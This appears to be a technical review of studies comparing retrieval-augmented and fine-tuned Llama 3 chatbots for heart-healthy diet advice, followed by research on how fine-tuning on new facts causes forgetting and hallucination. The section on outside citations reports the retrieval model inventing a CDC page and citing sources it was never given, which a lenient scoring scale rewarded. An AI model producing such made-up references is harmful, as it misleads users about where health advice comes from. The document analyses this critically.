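One of the 30 questions was "How can I reduce sodium in a heart-healthy diet?" The table summarises the parts of the answers that Parameswaran and colleagues quote.

| Attempt | Llama 3 with retrieval | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cutting 1,000 mg a day helps. Most sodium comes from packaged, prepared and restaurant foods. | No more than 1,500 mg a day for people with heart failure or high blood pressure. |
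| 2 | More than 70% of sodium comes from these foods, so read the labels. | Less than 2,000 mg a day, ideally around 1,500 mg or less. |
| 3 | Too much sodium can cause high blood pressure. Cutting 1,000 mg a day helps. | The Heart Association recommends less than 2,300 mg, ideally 1,500 mg for people with heart failure. |

The retrieval model's answers differed in emphasis but didn't contradict each other. Perplexity gave three different upper limits for sodium. *Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children* (Nakamura, Shinoda et al., 2026) mistakenly attributes the changing sodium limit to the retrieval model and uses this to argue for fine-tuning instead of retrieval.

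Perplexity's third answer gives the right organisation and the right two numbers, but it wrongly recommends 1,500 milligrams specifically for patients who may be an exception to that advice. The American Heart Association describes 1,500 milligrams as ideal for most adults and warns of some evidence that it could harm certain patients with congestive heart failure.

The retrieval model's answers closely follow two sentences on the American Heart Association's sodium page, one about cutting 1,000 milligrams and one about the 70% figure. This doesn't show that the answers came from the knowledge bank, because a newspaper published nearly the same sentences in May 2021, in a version of the association's article, and Llama's pretraining data may well have included them. A simple test would have been to change 1,000 to 900 in the knowledge bank and ask again.

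None of the quoted retrieval answers mentions the 2,300-milligram limit. The question didn't ask for it, so this isn't an error, but a person trying to cut down on sodium would probably want a target. The American Heart Association's leaflet for patients, *Why Should I Limit Sodium* (2020), already gave the limit. The sodium section of the 2021 statement gives no figure in milligrams, so the limit would have had to come from one of the web pages in the bank. On the association's current page, it appears just before the two sentences the model followed. If the page had the same layout in 2024, the limit was probably in the prompt and the model left it out.

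The model's harm score may also have improved partly because its answers left out numbers. A firm limit can be too prescriptive, and so wrong for some people, which is hardly possible with advice to read labels. The quoted extracts are too short to show how much of the improvement came from vaguer advice.

### Citations from outside the knowledge bank

The retrieval model scored 2 out of 2 for guideline adherence on every question. But it also cited Harvard Health, the Mayo Clinic and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), none of which were in its knowledge bank. Some of the links led to pages that didn't exist. In an answer about daily protein, the model cited a CDC recommendation with a dead link. The categories named in the citation were also unavailable, and the team suspects that the page never existed.

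The scoring scale allowed this because it rewarded the presence of one good citation:

- **0** if the answer cited no guideline or linked only to other kinds of sources
- **1** if it cited a legitimate guideline with no link or a broken link
- **2** if it cited a legitimate guideline with a working link

An answer that lists a working Heart Association page, a Mayo Clinic page and an invented CDC page gets a 2. It would still get a 2 with ten invented pages, because the reviewers checked only the links to guidelines. The paper gives no count of answers with outside or broken references. A citation precision score would count the invented CDC page as an error, so the three-page answer could get at most two-thirds.

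The scale also didn't measure whether the Heart Association page supported the answer, or whether the model had used it. "Guideline adherence" roughly meant "includes a working guideline link". The retrieval model had a considerable advantage on this measure because its knowledge bank stored the source of each passage and its prompt included an example of a correctly formatted citation, while plain Llama had to produce a web address from memory.

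The protein answer shows how a gap in the sources can let outside knowledge into an answer. Lichtenstein and colleagues recommend healthy sources of protein but set no daily amount. Unless one of the web pages gave one, the model should have referred the user to a dietitian. Instead, it seems to have taken the amount from parametric memory and then produced a reference to match.

There is no report of how often the model used the dietitian referral. A referral with no citation would have scored 0 for adherence, and the model never scored below 2, so it either answered every question or attached a Heart Association citation to its referrals. Like ALCE's citation scores, the adherence scale counts a plain abstention as a failure.

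A simple program could have removed the outside references by comparing each one with the list of documents in the bank. But the unsupported sentences would have stayed in the answers, and would then have looked as though they came from the Heart Association.

Unrestricted search produced worse references. For a question about high-protein snacks, Perplexity gave 12 links: eight to local Yelp pages, three to commercial websites and one to a runner's blog. The team couldn't verify three of them, and the text of the answer referred to only one. Restricting the sources helped here, even though it didn't keep out all other sources.

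### Weak points in the design

The association's guidelines served as both the knowledge bank and the marking standard. This is the right comparison for testing whether a model can be made to follow a chosen source, but a poor test of whether its advice is better in general. Only one system had the guidelines in its prompt, and a sound answer that followed another health body could lose marks. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (2026) has a stronger design in this respect, because it compares the same models with and without retrieval on 450 questions from an outside self-assessment programme.

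The prompts also differed. The general systems received a one-line request to answer as a dietitian and cite the Heart Association, while the retrieval model also received detailed instructions and a sample answer. The gap between the two versions of Llama therefore combines the effects of the passages, the instructions and the example. The example could easily explain much of the gap in guideline adherence. It is less likely to explain the fall from 12 inappropriate results to 1, but it may have contributed. Giving plain Llama the same instructions and example, without the passages, would have isolated the effect of the passages.

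The team found explicit guidance in the knowledge bank for 28 of the 30 questions, so the results mostly show how the system performs when its sources contain the answer. The other two questions produced only six answers, which is very little evidence of how it handles questions its sources don't cover. The figure of 28 may also be too high, because the team deliberately included topics that traditional guidelines don't fully address, such as ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, and the 2021 statement covers both in a single sentence about insufficient evidence.

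The reviewers had helped run the study, and the paper doesn't mention blinding them to which system wrote each answer. The retrieval model's formal style and "Citations" section would have made its answers easy to recognise anyway. The risk of bias is greatest for appropriateness and harm, which depend on judgement. The team reports a Cohen's kappa above 0.70, but good agreement doesn't rule out a shared preference. They published all the answers, so outside dietitians could mark them again with the obvious clues removed.

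The systems date from May 2024, and the general ones have improved a lot since. In *AI-Generated Diet and Exercise Recommendations for Cardiovascular Health* (2025), reviewers rated 8 or 9 out of 10 diet answers from each of four newer chatbots as appropriate, and none as inappropriate. The questions and reviewers differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but retrieval probably improves appropriateness less now than it did for Llama 3. The study is less informative about whether current models would still add outside references under the same loose prompt.

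The knowledge bank is also out of date, because the association replaced its 2021 statement on March 31, 2026. DeSilva (2026), in *Top Things to Know*, describes the main advice as largely unchanged, with more nuance on dairy, ultraprocessed foods and alcohol. In the new statement, dietary cholesterol is also no longer a primary target for most people. That could change how an answer like "one egg a day" is marked, which the reviewers had considered potentially harmful for patients with high cholesterol. A developer updating the bank would have to remove the old statement and any web pages that still followed it.

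## A model fine-tuned on Japan's food composition tables

In August 2026, Nakamura and colleagues kept Llama 3-70B and the same 30 questions about diet and heart disease, but dropped retrieval and fine-tuned the model on Japanese nutrition data. They deliberately gave up the option of replacing an outdated knowledge bank.

The researchers wanted a chatbot that a hospital could run on its own computer, without sending family health records to an outside company. The chatbot was part of a larger system that predicted a child's risk of becoming overweight and showed the prediction to the mother. The 121 mothers who tried the system rated its clarity, value and effect on their intentions close to 5 out of 5, but the only evidence about the quality of the advice comes from the 30 questions.

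On average, three dietitians judged 18 of the 30 answers appropriate before fine-tuning and 27 after. This large gain is puzzling because food composition tables lack the information needed to answer many of the questions.

### What the model trained on

Japan's education and science ministry, MEXT, publishes the tables. MEXT's *Standard Tables of Food Composition in Japan* (2023) covers 2,538 foods and 54 components, including protein, fats, vitamins and salt, per 100 grams of the edible part. Each value is meant to represent the food as people eat it across the country and throughout the year. MEXT's *Standard Tables of Food Composition in Japan* (2017), an English outline of the 2015 edition, shows what an entry looks like. Raw oatmeal has 380 kilocalories and 10 grams of water, and none of it is thrown away. (The ministry has since changed how it calculates energy.)

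Nakamura and colleagues made 2,481 training examples, which they describe as one for each food. But 2,481 is the highest index number in the tables, and foods added in 2023 have branch numbers instead, so the training set may have left out about 60 of them. This probably didn't affect the results.

Each example had an instruction, an input, an output and a rationale setting out how registered dietitians and obstetricians would reach the advice. The paper describes a representative example but doesn't print one. Here is an invented example that follows the description:

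| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Assess this woman's nutritional status and give her supportive feedback. |
| Input | Mother of a two-year-old. Height 158 cm, weight 44 kg, body fat 9 kg, BMI 17.6. Food entry: oatmeal, 380 kcal per 100 g. |
| Output | Your weight is a little low for your height. Try three meals a day plus a snack, such as oatmeal with nuts, and add olive oil or oily fish to a meal you already make. |
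| Rationale | A BMI of 17.6 is below the reference range, which starts at 18.5. Energy-dense foods and good fats raise her intake without making her meals bigger. |

The advice for a woman above the range would be to choose high-fibre staples, eat vegetables first, and replace sweets with yogurt, nuts or fruit.

The experts supplied almost everything useful in this example. The tables provide the 380 kilocalories, but not the meal pattern, the encouragement or the portion size, since all their values are per 100 grams. It is also unclear how the team matched foods to people. There is supposedly one example per food, but the one described starts from a person's body measurements. The paper doesn't explain where 2,481 such profiles would have come from, how many experts worked on the rationales, or whether software drafted any of them.

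According to the paper, the foods and portions in the outputs were taken from the tables' groupings "rather than generated freely by the model". That can only be true of the training examples, because the finished model generates every food and number itself when it answers a user, and nothing checks them against the tables.

### How the training worked

At the usual 16 bits per weight, Llama 3-70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than the 48 gigabytes on the team's single graphics card. They therefore used quantized LoRA (QLoRA), which rounds each frozen weight to one of 16 levels. This takes 4 bits per weight, or about 35 gigabytes in total. LoRA then trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix:

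W′ = W + (α / r) BA

W is the frozen matrix, and B and A are the two thin matrices that training adjusts. The rank r is the dimension they share, and a higher rank allows a more complicated change. Here r was 16 and the scaling factor α was 32, so the product BA was doubled. The team adapted four matrices in every attention layer, where the model combines information from different tokens. Given Llama 3-70B's dimensions, that makes about 65 million trainable numbers, or less than 0.1% of the model.

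The researchers trained the model on 2,233 examples and held back another 248 for validation. Each training step used 16 examples, so one pass through the data took 140 steps and three passes took 420.

The additions were probably large enough to store the tables. Even at 2 bits per trained parameter, the low end of what Tan, Du and Feng measured in a much smaller model, they could hold about 16 megabytes. The main tables contain roughly 137,000 values, which fit in less than one megabyte. But three passes may not have been enough for the model to memorise them, and the paper reports no results on the 248 validation examples. Asking the model for the protein content of 50 foods and comparing its answers with the tables would have been an easy test. Without such a test, there is no direct evidence that the model learned the tables. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model hallucinate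 more, as the next section discusses.

### The dietitians' ratings

Each dietitian marked each answer as appropriate or inappropriate. The table shows how many of the 30 answers they accepted.

| Dietitian | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 27 |
| B | 17 | 26 |
| C | 19 | 28 |
| Average | 18.3 | 27 |

Agreement among the dietitians was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure for three or more raters) of 0.86 before fine-tuning and 0.75 after. The published figures imply that they split two to one on three answers before fine-tuning and on two after, so they disagreed slightly less even though kappa fell. Kappa fell because 90% of the verdicts after fine-tuning were "appropriate", which raised the agreement expected by chance from 52% to 82%. The figures also imply that a majority judged 18 answers appropriate before fine-tuning and 27 after,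 and that all three dietitians accepted 17 before and 26 after.

The gain is unlikely to be due to chance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test for pass/fail results on the same questions. The test uses only the questions whose verdict changed. If nine answers improved and none got worse, the exact test gives p = 0.004. In the least favourable case, with 12 improving and three getting worse, it gives p = 0.035.

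The dietitians preferred the fine-tuned model's answers, but the study did not measure whether the answers cited sources or were supported by them. The paper also doesn't name a guideline that the dietitians used for marking, so an answer could be marked appropriate even if it cited no source or gave a nutrient value that differed from the tables. Nor does the paper mention hiding from the dietitians which model wrote each answer.

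### Where the gain could have come from

The tables could help with some of the questions. They show which foods are high in salt or protein, and the supplementary tables break down the fats in each cooking oil. But many of the questions require a judgement about a whole diet. The American Heart Association's *Here's how 10 popular diets scored for heart health* (2023) reports that ketogenic diets, which are very low in carbohydrate and high in fat, contradict the association's guidance. Food composition tables list the carbohydrate in every food, but they contain no information on whether avoiding it is good for the heart, how many meals to eat, or how much sodium is too much.

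The experts' rationales are a more likely explanation. Parameswaran and colleagues found that several harmful answers from the systems without the knowledge bank were too specific, such as giving a single calorie range for everybody. If plain Llama had the same fault in this test, training on examples that tailor advice to a particular person could well have corrected it. The improvement would be real, but the tables would have contributed little to it.

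Style may have helped too. Parameswaran and colleagues defined appropriateness to include tone, completeness and clarity. If the Japanese dietitians judged answers in a similar way, they could have passed a warm, practical answer but failed a dry one with the same facts. Training in Japanese may also have helped, since Meta built Llama 3 mainly for English. If the team asked the questions in Japanese, training on Japanese examples might have improved the answers whatever the examples were about.

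The fine-tuned model also received a system prompt, a few sentences of instructions given before each question. The prompt prohibited definitive diagnoses and discouraged steering users towards unsupervised medical action. The paper doesn't state whether plain Llama received the same prompt. If it didn't, some of the gain may have come from the prompt.

A few extra runs would help separate these explanations:

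| Control run | What a score of about 27 would suggest |
|---|---|
| Plain Llama 3 with the same system prompt | The prompt is enough. |
| Plain Llama 3 with that prompt and a few training examples in it | The model needs to be shown the style, but not trained on it. |
| Fine-tuning on the same examples, with nutrient values swapped at random between foods | The values in the tables don't matter. |
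| Fine-tuning on the table entries alone, with no advice or rationales | The tables matter and the experts' reasoning doesn't. |

The run with swapped values would probably score close to 27, because so few of the questions depend on an exact nutrient value. An easier check, which requires no training, is to compare the improvement across the eight categories of questions in the study's supplement, which lists the ratings for each question. If the answers about popular diets improved as much as those about protein and fat, the tables are unlikely to have caused the improvement.

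The test questions also concern heart disease, while the chatbot is meant to advise on child nutrition in Japan. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the questions for that use. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the chatbot would advise a mother on feeding a four-year-old.

### Is it as good as retrieval?

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reached "the same general order of appropriateness" as retrieval. They acknowledge that this comparison has weaknesses, since they ran no retrieval system themselves and their model gave 3 inappropriate answers out of 30, compared with the 1 in 30 that Parameswaran and colleagues reported.

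The bigger problem is that the two figures count different things. Parameswaran and colleagues graded three answers to each question. They rated the retrieval model's answers inappropriate on one question and "partially appropriate" on another ten, where at least one reviewer rejected at least one of the three answers. Nakamura and colleagues report one verdict per dietitian for each question and mention no repeats, so they apparently graded only one answer to each. One answer can't show whether a model would answer well twice and badly the third time, so their results have no category equivalent to "partially appropriate".

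Which system looks better depends on the measure:

| Measure | Fine-tuned model | Retrieval model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions not classed as inappropriate, out of 30 | 27 | 29 |
| Average appropriateness (0–1) | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Questions with no objection from any reviewer, out of 30 | 26 (one answer each) | 19 (three answers each) |

The last row puts retrieval at a disadvantage because it had three chances to fail on each question. If each answer from the fine-tuned model independently had a 90% chance of being appropriate, only about 22 of the 30 questions would get three appropriate answers in a row. The real number would probably be somewhat higher, because a model that answers a question well once is more likely to do so again.

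Average appropriateness is the fairest of the three, but it depends on how strict the reviewers were. Nakamura and colleagues point out that plain Llama failed on 12 of 30 questions in both studies, which seems to suggest similar standards. But the earlier study's count leaves out six questions rated partially appropriate. Plain Llama's average appropriateness was 0.48 in the earlier study and 0.61 in this one, so either the Japanese test was easier or its reviewers were more lenient. That difference is larger than the gap between fine-tuning's 0.90 and retrieval's 0.83. Retrieval improved on its own baseline by 0.35, and fine-tuning by 0.29.

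Thirty questions are also too few to separate 27 from 29. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 90% to 103% for 29 out of 30, which is impossible at the top end. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against that formula for small tests and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Arawjo also favours the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores, based on simulations with 15 to 100 items. For a share p of n questions, it is

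[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives about 74% to 97% for 27 out of 30 and 83% to 99% for 29 out of 30.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two systems are equally good, but a paired test wouldn't find a significant difference here either. Even if retrieval succeeded on two questions where fine-tuning failed, and the reverse never happened, McNemar's exact test would give p = 0.5. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 97% would require roughly 220 questions per system. These calculations cover only chance variation, so they understate the uncertainty when the reviewers and marking standards differ.

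### Does fine-tuning make answers repeatable?

Nakamura and colleagues object to retrieval mainly because they consider it unstable. Their example, the changing sodium target, came from Perplexity rather than the retrieval model, although that model's answers did vary in emphasis.

They also attribute "version opacity" to retrieval, but Parameswaran and colleagues used that criticism for closed commercial systems, whose owners can change the model without notice. The objection that retrieval depends on a network isn't convincing here either. The American Heart Association knowledge bank had only about 15,000 words, so a hospital could easily store it and the search software on the same workstation as the model.

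The paper describes the fine-tuned model as deterministic, meaning that the same question always gets the same answer. Whether it does depends on decoding, the step in which software picks each token from the probabilities that the model computes. If the software always picks the most probable token (a temperature of 0), the answer stays the same, apart from occasional differences caused by hardware rounding. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, the answers vary.

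Fine-tuning changes the probabilities of tokens but not the rule for picking among them. It can make answers more uniform by concentrating probability on fewer wordings, but small chances of variation add up over an answer. If the software picks a token other than the most probable one 1% of the time, it has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in a 200-token answer.

A retrieval system can be just as repeatable. If the collection and software don't change, the search finds the same five passages for the same question, and at a temperature of 0 the model would then give the same answer. The earlier study used a temperature of 0.5, so its answers could vary.

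Nakamura and colleagues don't report a temperature or any repeated answers. The random seed they list, 42, is a training setting that controls things like the order of the examples. They could test their claim by asking the fine-tuned model each of the 30 questions three times, as the earlier study did.

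## What happens when fine-tuning teaches new facts

Llama 3 probably couldn't recall most of the values in Japan's food tables before Nakamura and colleagues fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts like these can make it worse at recalling facts it had already learned. Researchers had suspected this for several years before *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested it in a controlled experiment.

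### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

The team used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?", which the model had to answer from parametric memory. To find out what it knew before fine-tuning, they asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples, because the choice of examples can change the answer. For each set, they collected one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four grades.

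| Grade | Rule | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right at temperature 0 with all ten sets | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Right at temperature 0 with some sets | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Never right at temperature 0, but sometimes right at 0.5 | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
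| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The grades are approximate. With 160 random attempts, some "weakly known" facts are probably lucky guesses. The team also accepted only exact matches, and 10 of the 100 rejected answers they checked were paraphrases of the correct answer or differed from it only in how specific they were. But the "unknown" grade seems largely accurate, since no fine-tuned model answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

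### How the damage builds up

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size in which the share of facts the model didn't already know ranged from none to all, and trained a copy of the model on each set for 50 passes. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model could answer them only with facts from pretraining.

The model learned unknown facts slowly. Its accuracy on a separate development set usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it gave the training answer for most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, accuracy fell, and it fell further when the training set contained more unknown facts. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at the early peak, but it prevented most of the later decline. The unknown facts therefore caused the decline, rather than a shortage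 of known ones.

A simple formula described test accuracy across all the training sets and passes fairly well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has fitted, and U is the share that consists of unknown facts it has fitted. If the model has fitted all of a set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%. If training stops early instead, with K at 45% and U at 5%, it gives 39.8%.

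The half-and-half model did better than the formula predicted, with 43.0% accuracy at its early peak and 38.8% after 50 passes. The formula predicts the size of the decline (3.4 points here, compared with an actual 4.2) better than it predicts any one model's accuracy.

Training on one grade at a time shows the damage more clearly. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

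| Training examples | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, early stop | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 training passes on unknown facts, the model failed on 44% of the questions that it had consistently answered correctly before fine-tuning. It also got worse at kinds of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming the founder of a company. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on these kinds of question, compared with up to 14 on the kinds in the training set.

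### A lost answer is not the same as an unsupported claim

Gekhman and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning. An unsupported claim is something else, because it depends on whether a source backs the statement. Here are some invented examples of how the two can come apart:

| Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Lost answer? | Unsupported claim? |
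|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sodium limit | Wrong limit, no source | Yes | Yes |
| Correct sodium limit | Correct limit, no source | No | Yes |
| Correct sodium limit | Wrong limit, citing an outdated page that gives it | Yes | No |
| Wrong protein value for oatmeal | Another wrong value, no source | No | Yes |

The experiment gave the model no documents and asked for no citations, so it measured only the answers the model lost. A retrieval system might supply some of those answers.

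*Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring unsupported claims. Its fine-tuned model reached 80% accuracy on questions similar to its training data, but about 40% of its responses included extra information from pretraining. That is a serious failure for a developer who wants answers drawn only from a chosen corpus. The model also recalled nothing about new entities with uncommon names.

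### Remedies that give up the new facts

Early stopping means keeping the version of the model that does best on a separate set of questions. It requires no extra training and avoids most of the damage, but only because training ends before the model has learned most of the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues also warn that a model trained on several tasks may have a different best stopping point for each.

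When the unknown examples were filtered out before training, accuracy at the early peak stayed about the same, and longer training did little harm. Meta applied this idea to Llama 3 by choosing fine-tuning examples that were consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. A filter shouldn't keep only the best-known facts, because training on "maybe known" facts gave the highest overall accuracy, apparently by teaching the model to recall facts it had learned less well.

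Neither remedy helps much when a developer is fine-tuning to add facts. If the nutrient values in the Japanese tables were new to Llama 3, a filter would remove most of the tables.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". In the half-and-half set, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8% at the early stop, and accuracy was still 61.8% after 50 passes. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions at the early stop, so correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

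### Keeping the old facts while adding new ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They trained each model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on highly known facts held out of training.

The smallest model learned the question format in the first pass or two, and its held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the team left out the new facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. The two larger models ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on less secure facts, dropping about 21 points on "maybe known" facts in the smallest model and 18 to 19 in the others.

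The team's main remedy is self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting away from its own earlier predictions. Training starts with one pass over known facts, to teach the question format. A frozen copy of the model at that point becomes the "teacher". The model still in training, the "student", then continues on the full mixture with this loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

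L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_distill = average over the batch of (τ² / |M|) × Σ KL(softmax(z_teacher / τ) ‖ softmax(z_student / τ))

- **L_task** is the ordinary next-token loss, which is high when the student gives the training answer a low probability.
- **z** stands for a model's raw scores for every possible next token, and **softmax** turns them into probabilities.
- **KL** (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when they match, and grows when the student gives a low probability to a token that the teacher considers likely.
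- **M** is the set of token positions in an example, leaving out padding. The sum runs over these positions, and dividing by their number gives an average.
- **τ** is a temperature, here 0.5, which makes the comparison concentrate on the likeliest tokens. The factor τ² keeps the penalty on a similar scale when τ changes.
- **λ** sets the strength of the penalty, here 1.

The student can learn new facts that the teacher also lacks, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the training answer places an invented town, Bergadena, in Greece, while the teacher gives Italy a probability of 60%, Spain 30% and Greece 10%. If λ and τ are both 1 and each answer is a single token, the loss is lowest when the student averages the teacher's probabilities with the training answer, giving Greece 55%, Italy 30% and Spain 15%. Greece is now the top answer, but Italy and Spain aren't pushed close to zero, as they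 would be in ordinary training. With τ at 0.5, the training answer still gets at least half of the probability.

The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Feed-forward layers, unlike attention layers, process the signal at each token separately and appear to store many of a model's facts.

| Training method | New facts learned (%) | Held-out old facts recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|
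| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known facts only | – | 95.8 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | about 95 | 81.4 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

Self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to about 2, measured from the 93% peak, and only slightly reduced new learning. The losses are about 18 and 5 points when measured against the model trained only on known facts, so self-distillation prevents most but not all of the forgetting. Penalising changes to the weights helped much less. LoRA, which many developers choose because it changes little of the model, helped only slightly.

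#### Training only the attention layers

Freezing everything except the attention layers protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. It still learned the question format, with 94.6% accuracy on the known training facts. This type of freezing is therefore useful for teaching a task or a style. According to an appendix to the paper, training the whole attention block isn't enough to prevent forgetting, and developers should train only one of its matrices. This contradicts the paper's results, in which training the whole block preserved 93.1% of the old facts, while training a single matrix preserved 90.1% to 92.7%.

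Nakamura and colleagues also trained only attention matrices when they fine-tuned Llama 3-70B on the Japanese food data. If the same pattern holds for LoRA in a much larger model, their chatbot may have learned the experts' style of advice but very few of the nutrient values. That would fit the suspicion that the tables contributed little to its better ratings. The chatbot would also have forgotten little.

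#### Messier training data

The team also trained the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, because most fine-tuning data isn't a list of single facts. The original model recalled 82.0% of held-out facts. Recall fell to 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, but rose to 85.2% after self-distillation and 86.0% after attention-only training.

The paper measures the losses from a peak recall of 86.9%, which ordinary fine-tuning reached after its third pass. Stopping there would have preserved these facts at least as well as either remedy. But the team chose the fourth pass based on the quality of the model's responses, and recall had dropped to 80.3% by then. How well early stopping works therefore depends on the measure used to choose the stopping point. The test had only 229 factual questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

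Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, had less success with a related method, in which the teacher sees the correct answer in its prompt. They trained three models on news too recent to be in the models' pretraining data. The models learned about as much news as they did with ordinary fine-tuning, but with both methods their scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 53–59% to roughly 36–40%. Another form of self-distillation kept those scores at about 54%, but the models could answer at most about 10% of the news questions.

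Zhu and colleagues also tried penalizing the model for drifting from its original version, which is close to what Kaplan and colleagues did. The penalty substantially reduced how much news the model learned, except at the weakest setting. One likely reason is that their teacher hadn't had a first pass to learn the question format. Kaplan and colleagues also saw slower learning when they skipped that pass. Self-distillation looks like the best available option for adding facts to the weights, but its benefits will probably be smaller on real documents than on lists of towns and countries.

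### Why new facts displace old ones

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model may learn to guess, because training rewards it for answering questions about facts it hasn't learned. It may run out of capacity to store facts. Or learning a fact about one thing may disrupt what the model has stored about similar things, which they call interference.

To separate these, they taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model invented facts about which country a place is in. In one version, the place names combined parts of real names, so Bergamo and Pasadena became Bergadena. In the other, the names were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both versions used the same question, countries and training procedure, and the model learned all the new facts in each.

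With a million new facts, the name-like places reduced recall of real ones by 39 points, while the random identifiers reduced it by only about 4. Limited capacity can't easily explain this difference, because both versions added the same number of facts. Capacity was also an unlikely cause because the facts take up little space. Picking one of 200 countries takes about 8 bits, so the million answers need roughly one megabyte, and Morris and colleagues estimate the capacity of a model this size at about 675 megabytes.

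The team then created two intermediate versions by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place name with pieces of random identifiers. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the new names were to those of real cities.

| Type of name (10,000 new facts) | Similarity to real cities | Loss of old facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
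| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more a new name resembled real city names, the more the model forgot. The kind of answer it had to learn made almost no difference. When the team replaced the countries with random codes, places with realistic names still caused about 40 points of forgetting. Training a model to recall codes, as a developer does when teaching it to cite documents by identifier, therefore doesn't prevent forgetting.

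A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Suppose the network stores each fact by linking a vector k for the subject (Milan) to a vector u for the answer (Italy). One training step on a new fact about subject j, with answer a, changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are dot products. The first product concerns the answers and determines how strong the push is. The second is the overlap between the two subjects and determines which old facts receive the push. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. The model forgets Milan's country when the score for Greece, or some other wrong answer, overtakes the score for Italy. This also explains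 why a penalty on the student's predictions works better than a penalty on its weights. The weight penalty limits every change equally, whether or not it affects a similar name.

The theory doesn't fit all the results. It predicts that total forgetting rises with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. Using the similarities in the table, that product is about 200,000 for a million random identifiers and about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should therefore cause far more forgetting, but they caused about 4 points and the name-like places about 10. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as a guide to which conditions cause more forgetting, not as an exact prediction, but even the predicted order is wrong here. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to almost any text and causes no interference.

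The experiment also doesn't rule out that fine-tuning teaches models to guess. It tested only facts the model already knew, but a habit of guessing would show up most clearly on questions the model could never answer. A model might also learn to guess about anything that looks like a town, which would produce the same difference between names and identifiers. The evidence that interference causes lost answers is therefore good, but there is much weaker evidence that it causes unsupported ones.

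### Which new facts do the most harm

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how the new facts were distributed. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model the details of 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes, but the questions about one attribute covered only the other 1,000 people, who were new to the model.

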